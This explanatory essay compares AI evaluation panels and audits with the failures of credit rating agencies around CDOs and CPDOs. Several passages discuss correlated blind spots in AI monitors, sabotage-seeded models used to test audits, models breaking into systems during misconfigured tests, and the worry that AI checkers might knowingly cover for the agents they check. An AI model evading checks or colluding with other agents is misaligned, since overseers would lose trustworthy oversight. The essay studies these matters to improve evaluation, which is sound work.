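Some evaluators use a panel of AI judges and take a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first one implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

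Effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

The formula gives 2.2 effective votes for nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Moody's diversity score for a pool of identical bonds comes from the same formula.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas agreement among nine independent judges would have made the answer nearly certain.

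*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result from labeling products for online shops. Its 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, had about 2.6 effective votes. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed each of its members.

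In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied stronger models from three different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each picked the better of two answers about 92 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their three votes provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

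Some of that correlation may come from errors in the answer key. If 4 percent of the reference answers were wrong, three judges that measured 92 percent accurate would show an error correlation of about 0.43 even if their real mistakes were independent, because the key would mark their correct answers wrong on the same items. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10 percent of the answers barely changed their results for ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that a few bad answers had little effect. The correlation figures for the strongest models are therefore less certain than they look.

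### Three checkers with one blind spot

Suppose three checkers examine an AI system, and each misses 10 percent of its faults. If they miss faults independently, 0.1 percent of the faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001) get past all three.

Now suppose none of the three can detect one kind of fault, which makes up 5 percent of all faults. If each still misses 10 percent overall, it must miss about 5.3 percent of the remaining faults (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10). If those other misses are independent, all three miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ of the total, or just over 5 percent.

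| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

Out of 10,000 faults, three independent checkers would let 10 through, and the three with the blind spot would let through 501. With the blind spot, the second checker roughly halves the number of missed faults, but the third hardly changes it. The blind spot correlates the checkers' misses, as the economy correlated defaults in the Gaussian model.

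The effective-votes formula does not give the share of faults that all the checkers miss. Here the error correlation is 0.47, so ten checkers are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. If each misses 10 percent of faults, treating them as 1.9 independent checkers gives a shared miss rate of 0.1 to the power of 1.9, or 1.3 percent, which understates the real figure by a factor of four. For an evaluator worried about serious faults, the shared miss rate matters more than the number of effective votes.

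Running the same checker again catches careless slips, but not a fault that the checker misses every time. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of one judge that differed only in their random starting point. Adding the second copy to a panel increased the panel's effective votes by only 0.11.

### Human evaluators with shared tools

People can also share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a serious fault. Three organizations test it, each with a 10 percent chance of missing the fault, and none of them raises false alarms. One clean report lowers the chance of a fault to 2.4 percent, and three independent clean reports lower it to about 0.025 percent. With the blind spot from the example above, three clean reports lower it only to 1.2 percent, so the second and third together only halve the chance that remained after the first. These numbers are invented,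 but they show how much the value of agreement depends on whether the testers share a blind spot, which a reader of the three reports usually can't see.

Evaluators could share a blind spot because they run the same test suites on the same software, or because they learned the job in the same few places. Hall and Thompson used METR's transcripts and human labels, and kept their prompt as close as possible to METR's because changing it would have made the comparison with METR's results less fair. But if METR's reviewers overlooked some form of cheating, both studies would mark an auditor wrong for noticing it. The agreement between the two studies shows that newer models can do the task, but it is weak evidence that the labels are right.

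Bad test software can affect several evaluations at once. Anthropic found that four incidents in which its models broke into real systems had all occurred in misconfigured tests from one outside supplier.

Evaluators may also depend on the same developer for access. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search. A second evaluator given the original 285 would have lacked the same transcripts. OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on METR's investigation, so the two reports are not independent confirmations.

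METR tested the selection of transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This check was more informative than rereading the same transcripts because it could have revealed missing ones. However, the messages also came from OpenAI.

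Human judgment may still be more varied than that of AI models. Kohli calculated between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, depending on the dataset, and 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the comparison is biased toward the humans, because the majority of annotators defined the right answer, so most of them could never be wrong together. The annotators were also doing a simple reading task, and no similar figure exists for professional AI evaluators.

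### Planted faults

An AI evaluator can plant faults in a system and count how many each checker finds. This is close to an experiment Moody's could not run, which was to cause a nationwide fall in house prices and see which bonds failed together. The evaluator can also rerun a checker hundreds of times on the same transcript, or change one detail and see whether the checker's answer changes.

Anthropic tested one of its own pre-release audits on three AI models that acted as saboteurs. Its automated auditor found only one of them on its own. A human auditor found the evidence for the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the software had scored as most concerning. The software helped to find all three, but a company that relied on its report alone would have missed two.

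Testing also makes errors easier to correct than they were in CDOs. If two AI checkers share a blind spot, an evaluator can replace one of them, whereas Moody's could not change American homeowners' exposure to house prices. But AI checkers might knowingly cover for the agents they check, a danger that mortgages did not pose. METR had this worry about GPT-5.6 Sol when it was reading about other agents.

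Planted faults have a weakness much like the one in Moody's data, which came from years of rising prices. People can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, so the test can't reveal a blind spot that its designers share with the checkers. Some faults are also hard to plant in a single transcript. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that a judge reading one transcript at a time will miss violations that are visible only across several.

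Detecting very rare failures also takes a huge number of trials. If something goes wrong in one session out of 100,000, an evaluator has to run about 300,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Ten thousand clean sessions would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000, which could still mean hundreds of failures a day for a widely used product.

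### Measuring independence between checkers

Comparing what two checkers find in ordinary work is not enough to reveal their shared blind spots. Wildlife biologists estimate an animal population by tagging the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. An evaluator could estimate the total number of faults the same way, using the overlap between two checkers' findings. In the blind-spot example with 10,000 faults, each checker would find 9,000, and they would have 8,526 in common. The biologists' formula estimates the total as 9,000 × 9,000 / 8,526, or about 9,500, which leaves out the 500 faults that neither checker can detect.

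The evaluator therefore needs a set of cases whose answers it knows independently of the checkers, either because it planted the faults or because experts worked through the cases by hand. Each checker should examine every case without seeing the others' results. The evaluator then compares the share of faults that all the checkers missed with the product of their individual miss rates, which is the share expected if their errors were independent. For example, three checkers that each miss 10 percent of faults would all miss about one fault in 1,000 if their errors were independent. If they all miss 50 in 1,000, shared misses are 50 times as common as expected.

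A test like this can be fairly small if the blind spot is large. If a blind spot covers 5 percent of faults, a test with 100 planted faults has a more than 99 percent chance of revealing it at least once. If it covers only 0.1 percent, the evaluator would need about 3,000 planted faults for a 95 percent chance.

Some shared misses occur only because a case is hard. Kohli accounted for this by grouping items according to how much human annotators disagreed about them. Difficulty explained 6.8 percent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5 percent with finer groups. Evaluators could also record which model, software, prompts and developer-supplied data each checker used, then change one at a time to see which causes the shared misses. Using models from different companies may do little to reduce them. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies had an average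 error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Google models.

Hossain and colleagues made a panel of AI judges more independent by adding weaker models. The errors of leading models and small open-weight ones had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5 percent of comparisons, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 percent by themselves. The extra judges were more independent partly because they made so many mistakes of their own. They might be more useful for finding faults that the leading models all miss than for voting, if someone has time to check the false alarms.

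## The constant proportion debt obligation: a AAA rating based on the arranger's inputs

A checker can also share an error with the company it is checking. In 2006 S&P gave a AAA rating to a new kind of note, the constant proportion debt obligation, after adapting the seller's model and accepting a figure from the seller that was little more than half the true one. Thirteen local councils in Australia bought these notes and lost more than 90 percent of the money they invested.

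The Dutch bank ABN AMRO sold a product it called a constant proportion debt obligation, or CPDO. The CPDO paid two percentage points above LIBOR, the benchmark rate for loans between banks, when AAA company bonds paid roughly LIBOR. That appealed to pension funds and other investors whose rules limited them mostly to highly rated debt.

### Larger bets after losses

A CPDO sold insurance against company defaults and held no mortgages. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (Gordy and Willemann, 2010) explains that investors' money went into a cash account, which backed a much larger amount of this insurance. The insurance took the form of credit default swaps, whose seller collects a regular premium and pays out if a company defaults. Traders call the yearly premium, as a percentage of the amount insured, the spread. ABN AMRO's CPDO notes followed two indices of spreads, one North American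 and one European, covering about 250 companies with good credit ratings.

The notes could insure debt worth up to 15 times the investors' money. At a spread of 0.35 percent, a $100 note insuring $1,500 of debt earned $5.25 a year in premiums. But a rise in spreads cost the note money even if no company defaulted. Every six months the note switched to a new contract, and it had to pay to get out of the old one, which insured debt at the earlier, lower spread. The loss was roughly the rise in the spread, times the years left on the contract, times the amount insured.

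A typical CPDO set its exposure with this formula:

Amount insured = multiplier × shortfall / (spread × years until the note matures)

The shortfall is the gap between the note's current value and the present value of its remaining payments, including fees. If the gap closes, the note stops taking risk and pays investors from its cash. If the note's value falls to about 10 percent of the original sum, the manager closes its positions and returns what is left to investors.

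Suppose a $100 note has ten years to run, payments worth $110 today and a multiplier of 4, and the spread is 0.40 percent. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out premiums and interest.) The shortfall is $10, so the note insures 4 × $10 / (0.004 × 10), or $1,000 of debt. Its contracts have five years left. Then spreads start to rise:

| Spread | Loss since the previous row | Value of the note | Amount insured next |
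|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40% | – | $100 | $1,000 |
| 0.50% | $5 | $95 | $1,200 |
| 0.60% | $6 | $89 | $1,400 |
| 0.70% | $7 | $82 | $1,500 (the cap) |
| 1.20% | $37.50 | $44.50 | $1,500 |
| 1.70% | $37.50 | $7 | nothing; the note closes |

If spreads had fallen back from 0.70 percent to 0.40 percent in the same steps, the note would have ended at about $101.80, because it insured more as spreads fell than as they had risen. If spreads had fallen to 0.30 percent instead of rising, the note would have gained $5 and cut its exposure to $667.

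The product was therefore a bet that spreads would return to their average. Gordy and Willemann accept that spreads on sound companies had tended to do so, and that premiums had far exceeded default losses. ABN AMRO saw the danger. The Federal Court of Australia's *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd* (2012) quotes the bank comparing the design to a casino strategy of doubling the bet after each loss.

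Moody's explained CPDOs with a coin game that Richards and Hundal later analyzed in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations, Zeno's Paradox, and the Spectacular Financial Crisis* (2012). A player starts with 1,000, including 900 from a friend, and always bets 1 percent of the gap between his money and 2,000. He stops if he loses 100. Richards and Hundal proved that he can never reach 2,000, even if he wins every toss, because each win shrinks the next bet. If he aims for 1,900 instead, he loses his 100 first at least 89 percent of the time. The size of the bets hardly matters, since anyone who plays a fair game until he wins 900 or loses 100 will lose about nine times in ten. A real CPDO had better odds because it earned premiums and because credit spreads reverse more often than coins do.

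Gordy and Willemann also calculated the daily value of a note almost identical to ABN AMRO's first one. The value started at 99, rose to 107.5 in June 2007, fell to 14 in March 2008, recovered to 82.9 by early May and hit its floor of 10 that November. The notes in the Australian case started at the leverage cap of 15 times and stayed there, so their exposure never grew, but they took the full multiple of every loss from the beginning.

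### What S&P took from the bank

In the 2012 case, Justice Jayne Jagot reconstructed how the first CPDO was rated. S&P's test simulated about 100,000 possible futures for the two indices, and a AAA note had to default in fewer than 0.728 percent of them. ABN AMRO had hired S&P before and employed two former S&P staff, so it had a good idea of how the test would work. It ran the simulations itself, found a set of inputs that passed, and pressed S&P, which it was paying, to adopt them. S&P had no finished model of its own and adapted one that ABN AMRO had built for an earlier product.

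| Input | ABN AMRO's proposal | S&P's first rating | Jagot's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting spread | 0.36% | 0.36% | close to the market at the time |
| Long-run average spread | 1.00% | 0.40% for one year, then 0.80% | no rational reason to stop at one year |
| Volatility of the spread | 25% | 15% | true average about 28% |
| Speed of return to the average | 40% | 40% | reasonable, but not a stress test |
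| Gain from replacing old contracts | 7% | 7% | defensible, but not a stress test |

The most damaging input was the volatility figure. ABN AMRO told S&P in five written messages that the indices' average volatility since they began was 15 percent, and Jagot could not establish where the bank got this number. S&P believed it, although she found that S&P could easily have calculated the volatility itself (paragraph 2658 of her full reasons, cited in CLMR's *Federal Court Ruling a Landmark Decision Against Credit Ratings Agency*).

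A simplified calculation assumes that changes in the logarithm of the spread follow a bell curve, with no pull toward an average. The chance that the spread will at least double within a year is then about 1 in 500,000 at 15 percent volatility and 1 in 150 at 28 percent.

S&P's rating committee did reject another of the bank's inputs, a long-run spread of 1.00 percent, which was about double the actual average. It assumed lower spreads and, to match what it thought were real market conditions, combined them with 15 percent volatility instead of the 25 percent ABN AMRO had proposed. The 15 percent figure came from a mistake by the bank, so the committee's attempt to be more realistic made the rating depend on that mistake.

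But S&P itself chose the one-year limit. Its simulations showed that the note would fail the AAA test if spreads stayed at 0.40 percent for two years. Jagot found no reason for the one-year limit except that the note then passed.

S&P also inherited the model's omissions. Higher spreads mean that investors see more risk, yet the simulated note did better when the long-run spread was higher, possibly because the model raised premiums without raising defaults. The model also left out what a CPDO would lose when companies in the indices were downgraded. ABN AMRO knew about this omission, and some investors asked about it, but the bank decided not to mention it to S&P for fear of opening "a can of worms".

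The expert witnesses agreed that a competent agency had to test the note under both expected conditions and exceptional but plausible ones. S&P had already assumed 35 percent volatility for another product tied to the same indices. With that figure and the bank's other inputs, the CPDO would not have qualified for a AAA rating. Jagot concluded that without the volatility error, S&P could not have rated the note AAA on any rational basis.

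According to Gordy and Willemann, two agencies that had not rated the first CPDOs also arrived at lower ratings. In April 2007 Fitch judged that the notes did not deserve even AA, while DBRS, a smaller agency, thought reasonable models could justify either AAA or BBB. As competitors, both had a motive to criticize, but neither relied on ABN AMRO's assumptions.

S&P was still responsible for its rating of Rembrandt 2006-3, the notes that the councils bought, despite the bank's false figure. By October 2006 S&P had decided that volatility should be 25 percent and had realized that falling spreads hurt the rating. On October 31 it rated the notes AAA anyway, treating them as a copy of an earlier deal and running no simulations. Jagot found that the notes would not have qualified for AAA if S&P had used either 25 percent volatility or that day's starting spread.

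### Who owed what to whom

Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a company that took deposits from councils, bought A$45 million of these notes and sold about A$16 million of them to the 13 councils. The notes collapsed in October 2008. Jagot held S&P, ABN AMRO and LGFS each liable for a third of the councils' losses. She found that S&P had been negligent and misled investors, that ABN AMRO had used the rating to sell the notes while knowing it was unreliable, and that LGFS had hidden a conflict of interest from its clients.

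S&P and ABN AMRO also each owed LGFS half of the nearly A$16 million it had lost on notes it kept. They each had to cover a third of the A$3.2 million it had paid to settle with StateCover, an insurer for which LGFS had bought an earlier series.

ABN AMRO argued that it had met its duty of care by hiring an independent agency. Jagot rejected this argument because the bank knew the rating was misleading.

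Three appeal judges upheld her main findings in 2014 (Federal Court of Australia, *Summary of Decisions of Interest*, 2015). On appeal, S&P accepted that its rating was flawed and mostly disputed whether it owed investors any duty of care. According to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014), the judges called the rating "unreasonable, unjustified and misleading" (paragraph 563). They held that S&P owed investors a duty of reasonable care because it knew they would rely on its opinion and could not do the analysis themselves (paragraphs 1260 to 1266).

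The appeal judges made each of the three firms liable to the councils for the whole loss, instead of a third, on the claim over false statements, according to Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment*. Liability for negligence remained split in thirds.

Courts in other countries may not follow the ruling. Clarke and Edwards (2014), in *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*, doubt that an English court would, because the ruling lets investors recover losses on a product whose default risk they never tried to assess. Their objection has some force against LGFS, a financial firm, but less against a small council that had no way to simulate 100,000 possible paths for two credit indices.

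### The coding error at Moody's

Moody's made a different mistake with the same kind of product. It wrote its own CPDO model in 2006, and by the end of the year it had rated notes from 12 issuers. According to the SEC's report of investigation (2010), a Moody's analyst in New York was asked in January 2007 to find out why the model's results differed from an investment bank's. The analyst discovered a coding error that had raised the model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, where one notch is the step from Aaa to Aa1. The error affected notes from 11 issuers, worth just under $1 billion.

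Moody's corrected the code in February but did not change the ratings. One committee member wrote in an email that he would rather accept lenient assumptions than allow "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". In April the committee voted against downgrading the notes, partly to protect the company's reputation and partly to avoid proving a competitor right. When Moody's began downgrading them in January 2008, it blamed market conditions and did not mention the error.

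The *Financial Times* revealed the error in May 2008. Moody's then admitted that committee members had considered inappropriate factors and dismissed three managers. The SEC did not bring a fraud case because it was unsure whether it had jurisdiction over a committee that met in Europe.

The newspaper also reported, citing leaked documents, that Moody's made two other changes to its method when it fixed the code, and that these changes allowed new CPDOs to keep getting Aaa ratings. Gordy and Willemann tried to undo such changes and found that the model still assigned almost no probability to the spreads seen in 2008. So although the bug gave investors a wrong rating, fixing it would not have made the model a good one.

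The Moody's analyst found the error because the bank's model gave different results from Moody's own. S&P had based its model on ABN AMRO's, so comparing the two could not have exposed a flaw they shared.

### The same dependence in AI evaluation

An outside assessor that relies on the assessed party's data, model and framing repeats that party's errors, even if it isn't trying to please anyone. The 15 percent volatility figure is the clearest evidence. S&P's fee may have made its analysts slower to question a client, but Jagot found that they believed the figure. An unpaid reviewer who believed it would have made the same error.

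The way data is framed is harder to check than a number. S&P could have corrected ABN AMRO's arithmetic and still missed the danger, because it was looking at the wrong period. The bank described volatility since the indices began in 2003 and 2004, so even the correct average came mostly from calm years. Gordy and Willemann used contracts on individual companies to trace spreads back to 2001, and found that spreads in late 2007 were similar to those in October 2002. They also ran S&P's model with 25 percent volatility, starting from March 2007. In 10 million simulations, the spread never rose above 1.02 percent within a year, but the actual spread reached 1.45 percent.

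The evidence comes from one small product. Euromoney's *Australian CPDO court ruling unlikely to inflict wider damage on rating industry* puts total CPDO sales at around $5 billion, far less than sales of mortgage CDOs in the same years. The court records are unusually detailed because the notes failed and investors sued, and a case selected this way cannot show how often agencies accepted false figures from banks.

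An AI evaluator can depend on the developer for the model version, the test settings, the logs and the time allowed. If the developer later changes the model, a correct report describes a version that customers never use. If the developer selects the logs, the evaluator may never see the worst behavior. An evaluator with only a few days may have to use the developer's own tests and so miss whatever they leave out.

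A test setting can mislead in the same way as the volatility figure. Suppose a developer's test gives a model one attempt at each dangerous task, and the model succeeds 5 percent of the time. An evaluator who accepts that setting will correctly report 5 percent. But someone who can try each task 50 times will succeed at least once on about 92 percent of them, if every attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success.

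S&P could have checked the volatility against market data. An evaluator of an unreleased model often has no outside data, because the model and its logs exist only on the developer's computers. How much the evaluator can verify therefore depends on its access terms. The evaluator can still write its own test software and investigate any difference from the developer's results, as the Moody's analyst did.

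The evaluator can also list which inputs came from the developer and report how the result changes if one of them is wrong. S&P knew from its own simulations that the CPDO would lose its AAA rating after a second year of low spreads, but a council could not learn this from the rating alone.

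## Moody's and S&P: payment by the issuer

ABN AMRO had chosen S&P and was paying it when it pressed the agency to accept inputs that produced a AAA rating. Many critics blame the agencies' failure mainly on this kind of relationship. Bush, in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, calls payment by the issuer the root cause.

The label "issuer-pays" runs together four arrangements, all of which were normal for CDOs before 2008:

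- The arranger paid the agency. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering*, put the typical fee for a large new CDO at $500,000.
- The arranger chose the agency and could take the deal to a competitor.
- The fee depended on the result, because an agency typically earned it only if the arranger used the rating. Otherwise it got a small fee for the broken contract.
- The arranger could hide an unfavorable opinion. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's rating business, who admitted that there was a lot of shopping and that the market never learned which agencies had seen a deal without being hired.

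Paying for an evaluation and choosing the evaluator don't always go together. A learner driver pays for her driving test, but she doesn't choose the examiner and pays the same if she fails, so her payment gives the examiner little reason to pass her. An AI developer can choose its evaluator without paying, by inviting one that accepts no fees.

A few banks controlled most of the business. In a sample the SEC examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 percent of subprime mortgage deals, and 11 accounted for 92 percent of the CDOs built on them. An agency that annoyed one bank could lose many future deals.

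### Honest agencies and inflated grades

Published grades can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose a complex bond deserves AA. Any agency that studies it has a 60 percent chance of rating it AA, a 20 percent chance of rating it AAA and a 20 percent chance of rating it A. The agencies' errors are independent and, on average, neither generous nor strict. A simpler bond is easier to judge, so each kind of error has only a 2 percent chance.

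| What the arranger does | Chance of an undeserved AAA, complex bond | Chance of an undeserved AAA, simple bond |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the only opinion it gets | 20% | 2% |
| Publishes the better of two | 36% | 4% |
| Publishes the best of three | 49% | 6% |
| Needs AAA from at least two of three | 10% | 0.1% |

When the arranger can choose among three agencies, the complex bond gets an undeserved AAA about half the time. This is called rating shopping, and it works like submitting several entries to Chatbot Arena and publishing only the luckiest. Investors could allow for it if they knew how many agencies had assessed the bond, but the arranger doesn't disclose the other opinions.

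Skreta and Veldkamp used a model of this kind in 2009 to explain why ratings failed when they did. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis. They argue that ratings failed because the securities became more complex. When a security is hard to assess, honest agencies disagree more, so the most favorable opinion is further from the truth.

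When investors insist on two AAA ratings, as in the last row of the table, an undeserved AAA is rarer than with a single agency and no shopping. But this protection depends on the agencies making independent errors. If the three agencies always made the same mistakes, the chance of an undeserved AAA would be 20 percent in every row.

S&P's treatment of corporate CDOs shows how ratings shopping can favor an agency with a lenient model. According to Benmelech and Dlugosz, S&P had assumed that companies in different industries defaulted independently, which analysts at Wachovia called outdated and implausible. After S&P updated its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list. S&P alone had rated 14 of those deals, and an analyst at Nomura thought their arrangers had probably shopped for the easiest test. S&P could have attracted those deals even if its staff sincerely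 believed the assumption.

### Changing the opinion to keep the client

An agency can also loosen its standard to win the deal, which is called catering. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad investments can default. The agency sets its fee, studies the investment and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer then either pays to publish the rating or declines it. If a highly rated investment defaults, the agency's reputation suffers.

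For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that the agency's analysis is right 80 percent of the time and that bad investments default one time in four. An investment that looks bad to the agency then has a 20 percent chance of default. With a fee of $500,000, the agency gains by rating it good if a default would cost the agency less than $2.5 million in future business. In a boom, when bad investments default only one time in 20, the chance falls to 4 percent, and the agency gains from the false rating if a default would cost it less than $12.5 million.

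Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflated ratings in booms, and they expect agencies to favor large or repeat clients, who have more fees to offer. Their model divides investors into sophisticated ones, who see through inflated ratings, and trusting ones, such as pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how their investments perform. An issuer will pay more for a good grade when there are more trusting investors.

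In this model, the market works less efficiently with two agencies than with one over a wide range of conditions. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer a second chance at a good grade. The basic model takes the cost of a damaged reputation as given. In an earlier model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, which Bolton and colleagues discuss, a single agency builds its reputation through accurate ratings and later exploits it by selling inflated ones. That would fit agencies that were known for toughness in the 1990s and lost that reputation in the next decade.

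Shopping and catering need different remedies. If the issuer owes the fee before it sees the rating, the agency has no reason to inflate that rating to earn the fee, but the issuer can still publish only the best of several opinions. Preventing that requires disclosing every opinion. Shopping and catering are also linked, because an agency caters only when its client could go to another agency.

### What the emails show

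In April 2010 the Senate subcommittee released internal emails from S&P and Moody's for its hearing on the agencies, part of its *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* investigation. The emails show that the agencies watched their market share closely. According to a December 2003 Moody's email, the derivatives teams had reached 96 percent of their market, against a target of 95 percent. Moody's was already downgrading mortgage bonds in bulk when an employee asked whether a drop in its share of CDO deals, to 94 percent in the third quarter of 2007, was a reason for concern.

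The most serious S&P email concerns a delay to a whole model, which affects every deal rated with the old version rather than one bank's deal. In March 2005 an employee wrote that a new version of LEVELS, the program S&P used for mortgage bonds, could have come out months earlier if staff had not needed to "massage" the figures for subprime and Alt-A loans (Alt-A falls between prime and subprime) to protect S&P's market share. But the employee wrote only that the B and BB levels needed raising for subprime, and the B, BB and BBB levels for Alt-A. CDOs mostly bought subprime bonds rated above BB.

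Other messages are about particular deals. In an S&P email from August 2006, the sender asked how many millions Morgan Stanley pays the agency and added, "How many times have I accommodated you on tight deals?" In April 2006, someone at Moody's preferred to keep a deal's levels unchanged because a large adjustment would be hard to explain to Bear Stearns. In a June 2007 message, the sender accepted a revised fee for one CDO on the understanding that the two sides would look for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". The subcommittee's list describes these emails as internal but rarely names the sender, and the June 2007 message reads as if it came from a banker.

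Some employees complained openly. One at S&P wrote that colleagues had become so dependent on their top issuers that they had a kind of Stockholm syndrome, which they mistook for creating value for customers. Another warned in June 2005 that changing criteria to win a deal put the entire S&P franchise at risk. A Moody's employee worried in 2006 that a bank was taking advantage of light reviews and a growing number of precedents. In July 2007, however, an S&P employee wrote that if the company fell, the cause would be arrogance, because greed motivated people there so little.

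Investigators picked these emails from a huge archive because they looked bad, so they cannot show how often an agency gave in. They do show that pressure reached the analysts, and testimony from two former Moody's managers supports this. Eric Kolchinsky told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he managed to refuse just one particularly questionable deal while he ran the group rating American CDOs of asset-backed securities. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt said banks readily threatened to drop an agency to get their way on a disputed point.

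The government's lawsuits also produced admissions. S&P settled in 2015 for about $1.5 billion, including $1.375 billion to the Justice Department and the states. In a signed statement of facts, S&P acknowledged that it had based decisions about testing and releasing updates to its CDO model partly on how they would affect its business with issuers. Moody's settled for nearly $864 million in 2017. It acknowledged using a more lenient standard than its published one for some Aaa structured securities, without generally announcing this. Griffin and Tang had found much the same gap between published and actual standards in the records they examined.

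In *Credit Rating Agencies: Sending a Clear Signal*, a defense of issuer payment from the Progressive Policy Institute, Mandel (2020) describes the S&P case as being about a few lapses in procedure. He says there was not enough evidence for a finding of fraud against either S&P or Moody's. No court made such a finding, because both companies settled. But the Justice Department, in the title of the announcement Mandel cites, said S&P paid "for Defrauding Investors", and a policy of timing model updates to suit clients is more than a lapse in procedure.

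### Shopping and catering in the data

If issuers shopping among honest agencies were the main problem, securities with a single rating should do worst, because other agencies may have refused to give them the same grade. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on 30,499 securities held in 534 CDOs by comparing their ratings at issue with their ratings in January 2008. About 6 percent of the securities had one rating, 59 percent had two and 27 percent had three.

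After allowing for differences in the type and year of the securities, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that those with one rating were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with two. Securities that S&P alone had rated did worst. Among securities that started at AAA, however, the choice of agency made no detectable difference. Without the adjustment, the share downgraded rises with the number of ratings, from 13 percent of securities with one rating to 16 percent of those with two and 22 percent of those with three.

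Benmelech and Dlugosz concluded that some shopping probably took place. They doubted that it caused the collapse, because more than 80 percent of the securities had two or three ratings. That argument is good against simple shopping but weaker against catering, because an arranger that can threaten to drop either agency may get two lenient ratings instead of one.

Griffin and colleagues looked for catering in 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, which included $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches. Moody's and S&P both rated 85 percent of these AAA tranches by dollar value. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, they agreed on AAA for 96 percent by dollar value.

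Investors valued a second rating, demanding about 0.04 percentage points more interest on AAA tranches that only one of the two agencies had rated. On a typical deal, the second AAA was worth about $1.5 million to the arranger, three times what the rating cost. Yet the CDOs with both ratings did worse. After allowing for the type of CDO, its year and its yield, Griffin and colleagues found that CDOs with only one rating had about 0.37 times the odds of an event of default, which is a breach of the conditions in the deal's documents.

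This result seems to contradict Benmelech and Dlugosz, but they followed the bonds that CDOs bought, and their data stopped before most of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs' own tranches until June 2010. Their comparison has a weakness, because only 11 percent of the CDOs had a rating from just one of the two agencies, and arrangers may have sought two ratings mainly for their weaker deals.

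The better evidence for catering comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues could see both agencies' assumptions. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of default probability differed by an average of 30 percent, and their estimates of default correlation by 57 percent. When the researchers put both sets of assumptions into S&P's model, the permitted AAA share differed by an average of 6 percentage points. Yet the agencies usually approved the same AAA tranche.

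Moody's and S&P adjusted their model results toward their competitor's. When Moody's model allowed 10 points more AAA than S&P's, S&P added about 7 points to its own result. When S&P's model allowed 10 points more, Moody's added about 3.5. Part of this could be arithmetic, because if all deals had an AAA tranche of about the same size, an agency with an unusually strict model result would show both a large addition and a large gap to its competitor. Controlling for S&P's own estimate of the deal's risk reduced the effect from 11 points to 7.

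The deals with large additions did not hold up, although they should have if S&P had good reasons outside its model that happened to bring it closer to Moody's. An S&P addition one standard deviation larger raised the odds of a more severe S&P downgrade by 93 percent. For Moody's, the increase was between 32 and 42 percent. When the crisis came, S&P also cut ratings further than Moody's on the deals where it had originally seen more risk. The agencies went back to their own first estimates once they no longer had a sale to protect, which is hard to explain without catering.

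### Who pays, and whom a competitor has to please

These studies can't isolate the effect of issuer payment, because every agency in them was charging issuers. S&P's switch in 1974 from charging investors to charging bond issuers, as Moody's already did, allows a cleaner comparison. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds before and after the switch. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and the difference disappeared once issuers paid. S&P's grades rose only for bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bonds were weaker.

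This shows that payment by the issuer affected ratings, at least for ordinary corporate bonds. It doesn't show that the new ratings were less accurate, because S&P might have been too strict before. The change also came three decades before the CDO boom, and the agencies kept their good reputations for most of that time.

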